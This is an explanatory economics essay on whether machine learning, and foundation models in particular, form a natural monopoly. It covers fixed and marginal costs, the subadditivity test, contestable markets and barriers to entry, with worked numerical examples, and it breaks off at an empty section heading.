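# Is Machine Learning a Natural Monopoly? Physical Barriers, Scale Economies, and the Roles of Compute, Data and Talent

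## What is being asked, and what machine learning needs as inputs

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more firms could. Railways, water pipes and power lines are the textbook examples. Some lawyers and economists argue that large machine-learning models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, have a similar cost structure, because a developer spends a vast sum to build the model and very little on each answer, just as a railway spends heavily on track and little on each extra passenger. Others call the likeness superficial because the cost of building a model of any given quality keeps falling steeply, unlike the cost of laying track.

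### Fixed, marginal and average cost

A school hires a coach for a museum trip. The coach costs $600 however many pupils ride in it, and each pupil needs a $10 ticket. The $600 is a fixed cost, which does not change with the amount produced. The $10 is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Average cost is the total cost divided by the number of units, so it is $40 per pupil for 20 pupils and $22 for 50. With a fixed cost F, a constant marginal cost c and a quantity q, average cost is F/q + c, which falls towards c as q grows. Economists call this fall in average cost economies of scale.

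But the coach has only 50 seats. When a fifty-first pupil signs up, the school needs another coach, the average cost jumps to about $33.50, and two coach companies can do the job as cheaply as one. High fixed cost and low marginal cost are therefore not enough to establish a natural monopoly. It depends on how large the fixed cost is relative to total demand and on where capacity runs out. The formal test accounts for both by comparing one firm's total cost with the combined cost of several firms producing the same total output.

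Sustained debate over whether machine learning is a natural monopoly is recent. Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, argued that some applications may be natural monopolies, especially where development and computing costs are high. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, saw a tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models and expected intense competition among less capable ones. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, extended the question to chips and cloud computing. In the same year, Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk of the research organisation RAND evaluated whether the model market meets the conditions for natural monopoly. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, revised their account after 16 laboratories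 had overtaken GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had led the field a year before. McNish (2026) proposed a five-part test for deciding which products governments should regulate as natural monopolies. A few months later, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, rejected the thesis for general-purpose models.

### How developers make and sell a large model

The product in question is the foundation model, a large model, trained on broad data, that users can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time, so a model is no longer a frontier model once better ones replace it in that group.

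Building a model begins with pre-training. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets a little better at predicting the next fragment of text. The run uses thousands of specialised chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Such estimates usually cover only the final run, not the trial runs before it, so they understate what a newcomer would have to spend.

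After pre-training, the model is trained further. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer trains it on a smaller set of examples from one field, or on people's ratings of its answers. Since late 2024 developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Engineers build a virtual environment that contains hard problems and a way to verify solutions, the model makes many attempts, and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour led to the correct ones. Goldstein and Salib regard this as the most important method of advancing capabilities today and date its rise to OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Like the pre-training run, the environments cost the same whether the finished model answers a thousand requests or a billion. The cost of fine-tuning for a particular use recurs with each new area of application, but not with each request.

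Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and its cost rises with use because every answer takes chip time and electricity. According to Korinek and Vipra, in November 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) of text from its GPT-4o model, about the length of a short novel, which they thought was close to the company's own cost. However, a business that replaces a worker's whole day with model output buys a great many answers, and Korinek and Vipra do not say what the total would be.

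Whether a cost is fixed or marginal also depends on the period considered. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, discusses the stock-market filing of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company has committed in advance to billions of dollars of computing, while its customers can leave whenever they like. Capacity under such a contract costs the same whether or not it is used, so much of the cost of inference behaves like a fixed cost until the contract ends.

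Developers can sell access to a model, publish it or keep it for their own use. Many people use a model through an app such as ChatGPT, for which heavier users pay a subscription. Other companies connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests over the internet while the model stays on the developer's servers. A developer may also publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, often from a website called a model hub. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its Llama models this way, under a licence that excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model pays for inference but not for pre-training, so a firm can enter the business of serving models without having trained one. Some developers keep a capable model to themselves, to write their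 own code or target their advertising better.

### What compute, data and talent contribute

Compute is the computing capacity (chips, data centres and electricity) that developers use to train and run models. It is especially important in training because of scaling laws, the observed regularity that a model's performance rises predictably with the amount of compute used to train it. Korinek and Vipra point out that this reduces a company's uncertainty when it decides whether to pay for a larger run. Compute is also a rival good, because a chip in use for one firm's model cannot be used for another's at the same time. It is expensive even for a company with fast-growing sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares that sum, for the first half of 2026, with revenue of $16.286 billion, so the expense was about 55% of revenue.

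Data is what the model learns from. Pre-training uses trillions of words of text, much of it from the public internet. Fine-tuning uses narrower data that the customer often already has, such as a hospital's treatment records. Data is non-rival, meaning any number of firms can train on the same text without using it up, so a firm that wants an advantage from its data has to keep others from using it. Reinforcement learning environments are a newer kind of training material, which engineers write rather than collect from users.

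Talent means the researchers and engineers who design the model, build its training environments and keep training runs on thousands of chips from failing. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek judged that demand for people able to build frontier models far exceeded supply, while engineers who could build less advanced models were much easier to find. An engineer works for one employer at a time, but it is harder for a company to keep an idea to itself. Researchers at Google invented and published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and OpenAI was the first to make it a commercial success.

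The inputs can partly substitute for one another. A better algorithm reduces the compute needed for a given result. Developers short of text can use compute to make up for it, by having a model generate synthetic data or practise against itself. A shortage of one input therefore need not stop a newcomer that has plenty of another. But a firm short of compute also tends to end up short of talent, because researchers prefer employers with enough chips for cutting-edge work.

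### The market for models and the markets that supply it

A question to ChatGPT passes through a chain of industries, which Narechania and Sitaraman call the layers of the AI technology stack. In their account of the chain as it stood in 2024, the application used a model, GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud, a network of data centres whose capacity customers rent. The cloud used processors that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. Competition differs a good deal from one layer to the next, as *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, May 2026) describes.

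| Layer | What it supplies | Competition in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Processors for training and inference | Nvidia dominant; other designers had about a third of the market by the end of 2025 |
| Chip manufacture | Finished advanced chips | Mostly TSMC's plants in Taiwan |
| Data centres and cloud | Computing capacity, often for rent | A small group of US companies |
| Foundation models | Models, through APIs or as downloads | Three US laboratories at the frontier, others and open-weight models close behind |
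| Applications | Products for the final user | Fluid, with newcomers against established software firms |

Machine learning also needs electricity, which is not on this list. The wires that carry power to a data centre are a classic natural monopoly, but several power plants can compete even though they also have high fixed and low marginal costs.

A finding about one layer does not carry over to the next. If a single company designed every AI chip, it could charge every model developer a high price, but that would not show whether one developer could serve the public more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib therefore confine their argument to general-purpose models, and they concede that this leaves out what happens when one company operates in several layers. Google, for example, makes its own chips, rents out computing capacity and develops frontier models. It competes with Nvidia, and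 some rival model developers depend on it as a supplier. Because companies can span layers like this, Narechania and Sitaraman treat the layers together. The narrower approach suits the question of what it costs to make and run a model, but the question of who can enter the market also involves the supplying industries, because developers need chips to make models.

### Why the label matters

In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the market most cheaply. Breaking it up or encouraging rivals makes society pay the fixed cost twice, so governments have tended to accept the single firm and control its conduct. Narechania notes that governments regulated the rates and service of railways, electric grids and telephone networks, and he suggests that similar oversight of machine learning could limit intrusive data collection and discrimination as well as high prices. Vipra and Korinek likewise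 wrote that producers of the most advanced models may need to be regulated like public utilities, with standards for quality, safety and equal access.

A market with few firms that is not a natural monopoly calls for other tools. Antitrust law blocks mergers that would raise prices and punishes firms that shut out competitors, on the assumption that competitors could survive if left alone. Narechania and Sitaraman think after-the-fact enforcement is too weak for AI, even where a market has several firms. They prefer rules set in advance, such as duties to serve all customers on equal terms and bans on owning neighbouring layers, along with publicly provided alternatives. Goldstein and Salib would do "nothing, at least for now", because the hope of temporary market power encourages innovation, and they think price controls would be especially harmful.

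Misjudging whether a market is a natural monopoly is harmful either way. If officials fix prices in a market that could have stayed competitive, they may discourage entrants who would have brought prices down, and the rules can remain after the reason for them has gone. American railways had a cost advantage in the late 1800s and lost much of it to lorries from the 1920s, and Goldstein and Salib quote a textbook as complaining that regulation often fails to "disappear" when the natural monopoly does. If officials instead wait for competition in a market that cannot sustain it, customers face an unregulated monopolist, which by then has the money and influence to resist regulation.

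The number of firms in a market doesn't always match the number that could supply it most cheaply. One firm might be the cheapest supplier while investors keep funding rivals, which duplicates some spending. Or several firms might supply the market as cheaply as one, while a shortage of chips or experienced engineers keeps newcomers out. Whether machine learning is a natural monopoly, and whether that would matter in practice, therefore depends on two separate questions. Could one firm supply the whole demand for models more cheaply than several firms could? And does a barrier, physical or otherwise, keep other firms out?

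## The definition of natural monopoly: one firm is cheaper than two

Machine learning is a natural monopoly if one firm could supply the whole demand for models more cheaply than several could. This definition depends only on cost, and economists took more than a century to state it precisely. They began with a list of industries in which competition kept breaking down, and settled on the formal comparison of total costs only in the late 1970s.

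### From gas pipes and railways to falling average cost

The phrase "natural monopoly" is older than the theory. Thomas Malthus wrote of natural monopolies in 1815, but he meant certain French vineyards whose soil gave a wine that no other land could produce. In 1848 John Stuart Mill described something closer to the modern idea. He argued that replacing London's several gas and water companies with a single company would save a great deal of labour, because rivals needed duplicate machinery and pipes. He did not expect competition to make up for this waste through low prices, since so few competitors would always end up agreeing not to compete. *On the origins of the concept of natural monopoly* (Mosca, 2008) traces the separate histories of the phrase, the list of industries, the cost theory and the call for government intervention.

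Railways turned Mill's observation into a political problem. Governments in Britain and the United States often chartered several companies on the same routes and encouraged them to compete. As McNish recounts, the companies overbuilt and fought price wars until all but one went bankrupt, or until they merged or formed a cartel. Charles Francis Adams, a railway regulator and later a railway executive, concluded by 1870 that competition was incompatible with the cheapest possible transport, because the cost of moving goods fell as traffic grew. In 1887 the economist Henry C. Adams (no relation) generalised the point to every industry with increasing returns, meaning that output grows faster than the labour and capital that go into it. He thought the state should control those industries and no others. Richard Ely's 1894 list of natural monopolies included railways, telegraphs, telephones,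 canals, harbours, gasworks and street-car lines, and he considered any competition in them temporary.

By the 1910s and 1920s, increasing returns no longer singled out a few exceptional industries. Most large factories had high fixed costs, so on a literal reading nearly all of them qualified as natural monopolies. Some economists wanted to regulate big business as a whole, and others wanted the government to subsidise fixed costs so that several firms could survive. In McNish's account, Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson resolved the problem in the 1930s by modelling firms whose products are similar but not identical. In their models, competition can survive high fixed costs because each firm has enough power over its own price to cover them, while close substitutes limit how much it can charge.

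Other writers tried to narrow the category by adding conditions. In 1902, Thomas Farrer required that the product be essential and impossible to store. Ely later added a high proportion of fixed cost and close similarity between the rivals' products. In his survey *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, Joskow (2007) objects that such lists mix two questions. One is whether a single firm would be the cheapest supplier, which depends on technology and demand. The other is whether the market will end up with a single firm, which also depends on how firms compete and whether an entrant can get its money back if it fails.

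Paul Samuelson's textbook, first published in 1948, reduced the definition to a single condition. According to Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations*, an essay on the history of the theory, Samuelson defined natural monopoly as "decreasing average cost over the relevant range of demand", and this remained the standard view until the late 1970s. Many students still learn a similar definition. CORE Econ's *Firms and markets with decreasing long-run average costs*, a current textbook chapter, defines natural monopoly by an average cost curve that slopes down steeply enough for one firm to undercut two. McNish uses another version, based on falling marginal cost. Joskow calls that version wrong, and the first example below shows why.

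### The subadditivity test

William Baumol published the modern test in 1977. He developed it with John Panzar and Robert Willig in a 1982 book, and William Sharkey devoted a book of his own to the subject in the same year. The test starts from a cost function C(q), which gives the lowest total cost at which a firm can produce the quantity q. For two firms, the condition is

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

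for every way of splitting the total output into q1 and q2. The same must hold for splits among three firms, four firms and so on. A cost function with this property at a given output is subadditive there, and if it has the property at every output it is globally subadditive. Sharkey's chapter *Natural monopoly and subadditivity of costs* (1982) makes the link to natural monopoly exact. Under idealised competition, subadditivity at the quantity customers want is both necessary and sufficient for a natural monopoly.

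"Every way" includes an equal split, a ninety-to-ten split and a split among a dozen small firms, and a single firm must be cheaper than all of them. If any split is cheaper, or even equally cheap as in the school trip with 51 pupils, the definition is not met.

Suppose a water company pays a fixed cost F each year for its pipes and a constant cost c for each cubic metre, so that C = F + cq. One company supplying the whole quantity Q pays F + cQ, while k companies pay kF + cQ in total, however they divide the customers. Each additional company raises the total by F, so the cost function is subadditive at every output. Marginal cost stays at c throughout, and the single company's advantage comes entirely from spreading F over more water. A definition that requires falling marginal cost would therefore miss the simplest case of natural monopoly.

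Falling average cost guarantees subadditivity for any single product. If average cost falls all the way up to Q, splitting Q among several firms costs more than having one firm produce it all, because each smaller firm has a higher average cost. Samuelson's condition is therefore sufficient, but it is not necessary, because one firm can remain the cheapest supplier after its average cost has started to rise.

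A quarry illustrates this. It costs $100 a day to keep open, and each tonne is harder to dig than the last, so that q tonnes cost another q² dollars and the total is C = 100 + q². Average cost is 100/q + q, which is $25 a tonne at 5 tonnes, falls to its lowest point of $20 at 10 tonnes, and is back at $25 at 20 tonnes. Samuelson's condition therefore holds only up to 10 tonnes. Two quarries would minimize their combined cost by dividing the output equally, which would bring it to 200 + Q²/2. One quarry costs 100 + Q², so it is cheaper when Q² is less than 200, or up to about 14.1 tonnes. Between 10 and 14.1 tonnes, the single quarry is past its most efficient size, but a second one would add $100 in fixed cost and save less than $100 in digging. Joskow works through the same curve in different units, C = 1 + q², and finds the limit at the square root of 2.

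### Why the size of the market matters

With the quarry's cost function, the cheapest number of firms rises with demand.

| Tonnes demanded per day | Total cost, one quarry | Total cost, two quarries | Total cost, three quarries | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $164 | $232 | $321 | One |
| 12 | $244 | $272 | $348 | One |
| 14 | $296 | $298 | $365 | One, by $2 |
| 15 | $325 | $312.50 | $375 | Two |
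| 20 | $500 | $400 | $433 | Two |
| 30 | $1,000 | $650 | $600 | Three |

The technology is the same in every row, but a town that buys 12 tonnes of stone a day has a natural monopoly in stone, and it no longer has one when it grows enough to buy 15. *Natural Monopoly and Its Regulation* (Posner 1999, first published in 1969) treats natural monopoly as a relationship between demand and the technology of supply, whatever the number of firms actually in the market. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol 1982) makes the same point with a firm whose average cost is lowest at 10,000 units a year. If the industry sells 50,000 units, five such firms supply it most cheaply. The same industry could be a natural monopoly at one level of output, a natural duopoly (cheapest with exactly two firms) at another, and cheapest with seventy-three firms at a third.

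Growth does not have this effect on the water company, because its average cost never turns upwards. One company stays cheapest at any size, but its percentage cost advantage shrinks as the market grows. Suppose the pipes cost $100 million a year and each cubic metre costs $1. When customers use 100 million cubic metres, a second company raises the total cost from $200 million to $300 million, or by half. When they use 10 billion, it raises the total from $10.1 billion to $10.2 billion, or by about 1%. The water company is a natural monopoly in both markets, but in the larger one a rival would add relatively little to the total cost. Joskow likewise observes that in many competitive industries firms have economies of scale, yet having several of them costs society little. Anyone who claims that one developer should train the models everyone uses has to consider whether that would be much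 cheaper than having several developers, or only slightly cheaper.

Real cost curves often lie between the two examples. Baumol reports that the economists who measured them seemed unanimous that average cost falls at first, then stays level over some range and may later rise. If it is level from 1,000 to 2,000 units, one firm is the cheapest way to supply 1,500, because two firms could not both reach 1,000. At 2,000 units, two firms making 1,000 each cost the same as one, so cost does not determine how many firms there should be.

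New technology can also shift the cost curve. Large coal, hydroelectric and nuclear plants once gave electricity generation strong economies of scale. Knowledge Problem credits the combined-cycle gas turbine of the 1980s, which was efficient at a smaller size, with making competitive wholesale power markets possible.

### When the cheapest firm cannot hold its market

A single firm can be the cheapest supplier and still lose customers to an entrant. One quarry can supply the town's 12 tonnes a day for $244, so it has to charge about $20.33 a tonne to break even. A newcomer opens a second quarry, digs only 10 tonnes a day at an average cost of $20, and sells them at $20.20. It makes a profit of $2 a day and turns the remaining buyers away. The original quarry is left with 2 tonnes to sell, which cost it $104, or $52 a tonne. If nobody will pay that much, it closes and some buyers go without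 stone. If it stays open, the town's 12 tonnes cost $304 to produce instead of $244.

Economists call a price sustainable if no entrant can make a profit by undercutting it. Between 10 and 14.1 tonnes, the single quarry is the cheapest arrangement but has no sustainable price at which it can serve everyone and break even. The water company can sustain a price equal to its average cost, because any entrant that serves fewer customers has a higher average cost and would lose money. A newcomer can profitably undercut the quarry only if it can open and close without losing its investment, and if the original quarry does not cut its price in time. Both conditions are rare in heavy industry.

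Baumol found a related weakness when he looked at markets over several years. Where long-lived equipment has economies of scale, rivals can in the long run replace the lowest-cost producer, and their entry wastes resources. So although the threat of entry usually restrains a monopolist, it can also raise the cost of supplying the market.

Some accounts make sustainability part of the definition. Knowledge Problem, for example, includes in subadditivity the requirement that entry be unprofitable. Joskow treats sustainability and subadditivity separately, which is preferable because the combined definition would exclude the town's quarry at 12 tonnes, even though a second quarry would plainly waste money.

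### Firms with more than one product

Most firms sell several things, and a railway that carries both freight and passengers cannot simply add tonnes to travellers to get a single output. Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms would. With two products the condition is

C(q1, q2) < C(q1, 0) + C(0, q2)

where C(q1, 0) is the cost of a firm that makes only the first product. Consider a telephone company that spends $100 on a line, $20 on equipment for local calls, $20 on equipment for long-distance calls, and $1 on each call. Both services together cost it $140 plus $1 a call. Two specialised companies would each need a line, so together they would pay $240 plus $1 a call. The $100 saving is an economy of scope.

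For several products, subadditivity means that one firm can supply the whole bundle at a lower total cost than two or more firms could, however they divide it. Two rivals might each specialise in one service, each offer both services to half the customers, or split the work so that one does a little of everything and the other handles only long-distance calls. The telephone company meets this condition for every division because any second firm would need another line, whatever it sold.

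Scale is also harder to measure, because there is no single quantity to divide the cost by. Baumol's solution is to hold the mix of products fixed. If a factory makes boots and shoes in a constant proportion, economists can ask whether the cost per bundle, called ray average cost, falls as the factory makes more bundles. Ray average cost leaves out what happens when the mix changes, so economists also use average incremental cost, which is the extra cost of adding one product, divided by the quantity of that product. If the telephone company already offers long-distance calls, adding local service costs it $20 plus $1 a call, so the average incremental cost is $3 for 10 local calls and $1.20 for 100.

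Economies of scale are enough to establish natural monopoly when there is one product, but not when there are several. Joskow takes an example from Sharkey's book in which C = q1 + q2 + (q1q2)^(1/3), where the last term is the extra cost of making both products in one firm. A combined firm pays $20 to make 8 units of each product and about $38.35 to make 16 of each. Its cost less than doubles when its output doubles, so it has economies of scale. But two specialised firms could make 8 units of each for a total of $16, so the combined firm is not a natural monopoly.

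Economists therefore need evidence of economies of scope as well as scale. According to Joskow, an industry with several products is a natural monopoly if there are economies of scope and the average incremental cost of every product falls as its output grows. Economies of scope are always necessary, but economies of scale at the current output are not, for the same reason as in the quarry. The dictionary entry *Subadditivity* (Sharkey, 2018) concludes that a valid test for several products should not depend entirely on a test for economies of scale.

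### What the test takes as given

The basic test assumes that all firms make the same product. The case for a single supplier changes if customers want different things from different suppliers. Coca-Cola and Pepsi-Cola have duplicate managers, advertising budgets and bottling plants, and McNish asks why, on cost grounds alone, there should be both. Some people prefer one to the other, but a cost function for cola does not include that preference. McNish therefore counts a product as a natural monopoly only where suppliers' products differ little, and he notes that almost all software would otherwise qualify. Films also cost a lot to make and very little to copy, yet CORE Econ describes the film industry as highly competitive because each film competes with others.

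Whether an industry is a natural monopoly can depend on how an analyst defines the market. Joskow asks whether cable and satellite television are one market or two, and whether two brands of breakfast cereal are close enough substitutes to share a market. A supermarket may be a natural monopoly if its market is one neighbourhood, but shoppers can drive to the next. A narrow definition makes natural monopoly easier to find, but it also makes the finding less important, because substitutes outside the market still restrain the price.

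The test also holds technology and input prices fixed. It assumes that all potential firms have the same methods available, pay the same for their inputs and produce without waste. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing one water company with two, but they leave out the possibility that a monopolist would become careless or that a rival would find a better method. Posner mentions the worry that a monopolist may have less incentive to be efficient, though he doubts that regulation does better. Project Syndicate's *The Unnatural Death of Natural Monopoly* goes further and dismisses the concept as largely irrelevant to dynamic modern economies. The omissions don't justify that conclusion. If technology keeps changing, economists have to repeat the comparison and allow for the innovation that competition might bring, but two suppliers can still cost more than one in the meantime.

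Finally, the test does not show whether other firms can enter. Sharkey does not count a monopoly as natural if it rests on a patent or on control of an essential input, and expects most such monopolies to be temporary. When several firms serve a market that is a natural monopoly, Posner expects that either mergers and failures will leave only one or the firms will go on using more resources than necessary. Joskow is more cautious, because in many models of imperfect competition two or more firms survive despite economies of scale. To predict what will happen, an economist also needs to know how much of an entrant's spending is sunk, meaning the firm cannot recover it on leaving. The test's cost function assumes that firms can rent equipment from one period to the next, so it leaves out sunk costs.

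### The difficulty of measuring subadditivity

Joskow finds surprisingly little empirical work on whether the usual examples of natural monopoly meet the definition, given how much theory economists have written. Electricity has been studied the most, and there are smaller literatures on water, telephones, cable television and urban transport. These studies tend to find economies of scale up to some size of firm, which is not enough to establish natural monopoly because the test requires the cost of every possible division of the market, including divisions that have never existed. If one company has always supplied a country's telephone service, nobody can observe what two companies would have spent, so researchers have to estimate a cost function from the monopolist's history and use it to calculate the costs of hypothetical smaller firms.

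The best-known attempt concerned the Bell System, the company that ran most of the American telephone network until its breakup in 1984. The US Justice Department had commissioned economic studies for its antitrust case against the company. David Evans and James Heckman estimated Bell's cost function from annual data for 1947 to 1977, with local and long-distance calls as the two products. *A Test for Subadditivity of the Cost Function* (Evans and Heckman, 1984) compares the cost of one firm with that of two imaginary firms sharing the same output, and considers only splits within the range of output that Bell had actually experienced. This limit avoids wild extrapolation. One cheaper split within the range is enough to reject natural monopoly, but finding none does not confirm it, because a cheaper split might exist outside the range. Evans and Heckman rejected natural monopoly for the Bell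 System.

Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi (1988), in *More on Breaking Up Bell*, used the same data and type of equation but reached the opposite conclusion for all 20 years they covered. They changed only the method of estimation. Evans and Heckman had fitted a curve through the middle of the observations, whereas Charnes and colleagues estimated the lowest cost that the data would support. Even after simplification, the equation had 21 unknown coefficients, and there were only 31 annual observations from which to estimate them. Evans and Heckman's own statistical tests had also rejected some of the properties that economic theory requires of a cost function, but they imposed those properties anyway, as other researchers did. Charnes and colleagues also found errors in the underlying figures.

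Later work did not settle the matter. *The Cost Structure of Australian Telecommunications* (Bloch, Madden and colleagues, 2001) lists six sets of results for Bell, of which five support natural monopoly and only Evans and Heckman's rejects it. The five-to-one count is less convincing than it sounds because the studies use essentially the same 31 years of data. Bloch and colleagues call the evidence "largely unhelpful". One problem is the translog, the type of equation Evans and Heckman used, which is built from logarithms of output and becomes unreliable as output approaches zero. A test for economies of scope needs the costs of a firm that offers only local calls, and that firm's long-distance output is zero, so the equation is least reliable for the case the test depends on.

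Bloch and colleagues estimated a cost function for Australia's publicly owned telephone system from annual reports for 1926 to 1991, and they rejected natural monopoly for every year after 1945. Their data covered a longer period than the Bell researchers' data, but again came from one organisation, and they too used a translog equation. Research on railways has pointed the other way. In *Subadditivity Tests for Network Separation with an Application to US Railroads*, Ivaldi and McCullough studied American freight railways from 1978 to 2001 to see whether competing train operators could share a common track. They found savings from keeping track and trains in one company (vertical economies) and from combining operators (horizontal economies).

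Joskow also notes that many studies, even those with plenty of firms to compare, confuse economies of scale with economies of density, which come from serving more customers in the same area. A gas distributor with three million customers may not lower its cost per customer by expanding into the next city, so a researcher comparing distributors of different sizes would find that economies of scale had run out. But it would still be very expensive for a second company to lay its own pipes down the same streets.

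## What makes entry hard: sunk costs and physical infrastructure

A firm deciding whether to enter a market compares its own costs with the revenue it expects after entry, and has no reason to consider the industry's total cost. A rival can therefore enter and take customers even when a single firm could supply the whole market most cheaply. Conversely, a company with a patent on a simple drug may be the only seller for years, even though ten factories could make the drug as cheaply as one.

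### Fixed costs that a firm cannot get back

Entry depends more on how much a newcomer would lose if it failed than on how much it has to spend. A removals firm that buys a van for $50,000 and gives up a year later can sell the van for perhaps $40,000. If it spends the same $50,000 advertising a brand that fails, it gets nothing back. Both costs are fixed, but only the advertising is wholly sunk. Joskow defines sunk costs as arising from long-lived physical or human assets that are worth less in another use or place.

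Most investments are partly sunk and partly recoverable. Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, observes that an airline can resell its aircraft but cannot recover what it spent on attracting customers and working out its routes. He counts most spending on research and development as sunk too.

Sunk costs change how a company sets prices. Before a water company lays its pipes, it needs to expect a price that will cover them. Once it has laid them, it can't get that money back by shutting down, so it is better off selling water at any price above its running cost than not selling it. A potential rival that has laid no pipes still needs a price that covers both the pipes and the running cost. Joskow remarks that without sunk costs there would be no real difference between a firm inside the market and one outside it.

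### When the threat of entry restrains a monopolist

Baumol, Panzar and Willig developed a theory of markets in which no costs are sunk. They called a market contestable if entry is free and exit is costless. Baumol used "free entry" to mean that a newcomer has no disadvantage in technique or in customers' opinion of its product, though it may still have to spend money to set up. Exit is costless if a firm can leave and recover whatever it spent on entering.

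Suppose the water company, with $100 million a year in pipe costs and a running cost of $1 per cubic metre, sells 100 million cubic metres a year at an average cost of $2. Suppose also, unrealistically, that anyone can rent an identical network by the week. If the company charges $2.50, a newcomer can rent a network, charge $2.40 and take every customer. When the company cuts its price in response, the newcomer returns the pipes and keeps what it has earned. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. To prevent it, the company has to charge $2, the lowest price that covers its costs, even though it has no actual competitor. It also has to avoid waste, because unnecessary costs would let a newcomer undercut it.

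Baumol offered contestability as a benchmark and said that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable. If they were, a natural monopoly would need no regulator, and breaking up a large firm would only raise costs.

The main objection is that hit-and-run entry pays only if the newcomer can collect its gains before the incumbent changes its price. Schwartz (1986), in *The Nature and Scope of Contestability Theory*, showed that even where exit is easy, such entry is unprofitable if the incumbent responds quickly enough, and he judged from the available evidence that incumbents do. A water company can announce a new tariff overnight, while a rival needs years to earn back the cost of a network. A newcomer could try to protect itself by signing customers to long contracts before it builds, but Schwartz thought the threat of such contracts was also unlikely to hold prices down. Joskow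 likewise argues that in most industries, especially those that economists associate with natural monopoly, firms can change prices much faster than they can change capacity.

Stiglitz found that even a tiny sunk cost can be enough to remove the threat of entry. Suppose a product costs any firm $1 per unit to make, and entering the market costs $1,000 that a newcomer cannot recover. The incumbent makes $1 million a year at the monopoly price. If a second firm enters and the two undercut each other, the price falls to $1 and neither earns anything above its running cost. The newcomer is then $1,000 worse off than if it had stayed out. It foresees this and does not enter, so the incumbent keeps charging the monopoly price. This holds even though the incumbent once paid the same $1,000.

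This result depends on what the newcomer expects after entry. If it expects the incumbent to share the market peacefully, it will enter, but customers may gain little because the two firms do not want to compete on price. The fiercer the competition a newcomer expects, the less the threat of its entry restrains the incumbent. Stiglitz concluded that contestability is a particularly poor guide to industries where technology is changing, because research involves both increasing returns and sunk costs.

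### Two definitions of a barrier to entry

Economists disagree about whether a sunk cost that every firm has to pay is a barrier to entry. Joe Bain defined a barrier in 1956 as an advantage that lets established firms keep charging more than the competitive price without attracting new ones. George Stigler replied in 1968 that a barrier is a production cost that newcomers bear and established firms do not.

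Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, compares the two definitions in a model where they give different answers. To illustrate the model, suppose a salt works evaporates sea water in shallow pans and, for simplicity, costs nothing to run. Its owner pays $1.5 million a year on the loan that built it, whether or not it produces, and the pans have no other use. Customers would take 100,000 tonnes a year if salt were free, and they buy 1,000 tonnes less for every dollar added to the price per tonne. If it is the only salt works, it earns the most by selling 50,000 tonnes at $50 a tonne, which brings in $2.5 million a year and leaves a profit of $1 million.

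Schmalensee assumes that if a second firm built an identical plant, each firm would choose its output given what the other produces, which is called Cournot competition. Each would sell about 33,300 tonnes at $33.33 and take in $1.11 million a year. The newcomer would lose almost $400,000 a year, so it stays out, and the established firm can keep its price at $50, against an average cost of $30, for as long as conditions stay the same. Bain would call this a barrier to entry, but Stigler would not, because the established firm pays the same $1.5 million that a newcomer would have to pay.

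Varying the cost of the works shows which definition better predicts what happens.

| Yearly cost to the established firm | Yearly cost to a newcomer | Newcomers that enter | Resulting price | Barrier under Bain | Barrier under Stigler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | $1.5 million | None | $50 | Yes, complete | None |
| $1 million | $1 million | One | $33.33 | Yes, lower | None |
| $0.5 million | $0.5 million | Two | $25 | Yes, lower still | None |
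| $0.2 million | $1 million | One | $33.33 | Yes, as in the second row | Yes, $0.8 million |

The number of newcomers depends only on what a newcomer has to pay, because the established firm's own spending is already sunk. A monopolist can therefore be safe from entry even where Stigler would see no barrier, as in the first row. It can also face entry where he would see a large barrier, as in the last row.

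Schmalensee defends Bain's definition for antitrust purposes because officials examining a merger want to know whether newcomers would undo a price increase, and the definition addresses that directly. He takes as given that US antitrust policy aims to protect consumers, and he does not claim that the definition suits every purpose. An economist who also counts firms' profits may think some entry undesirable. When a works costs $1 million a year, the second one saves consumers about $970,000 but reduces the combined gain to consumers and firms by about $300,000, because the industry now pays for two sets of pans. The salt industry is a natural monopoly in every row of the table, but a single firm keeps the market to itself only in the first row.

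Bain also distinguished between blockaded and deterred entry, as Joskow recounts. Entry is blockaded if the incumbent can charge the full monopoly price without attracting a competitor, as with the $1.5 million works. Otherwise, the incumbent may have to deter entry at some expense, for example by building capacity it does not need or tying customers to long contracts. If deterrence costs too much, the incumbent may accommodate a new competitor and try to keep it small.

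Sunk costs have a weaker effect without economies of scale. In a town with hundreds of small restaurants, for example, owners might discover only after opening whether their kitchens are efficient. Some would fail and lose their investment, so people would open restaurants only if prices were high enough to make up for that risk. But if all the restaurants merged and raised their prices, new ones would open until prices came down again. Schmalensee concludes that sunk costs raise prices in this case but do not protect the merged firm from new competitors.

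### Costs that block entry only in combination

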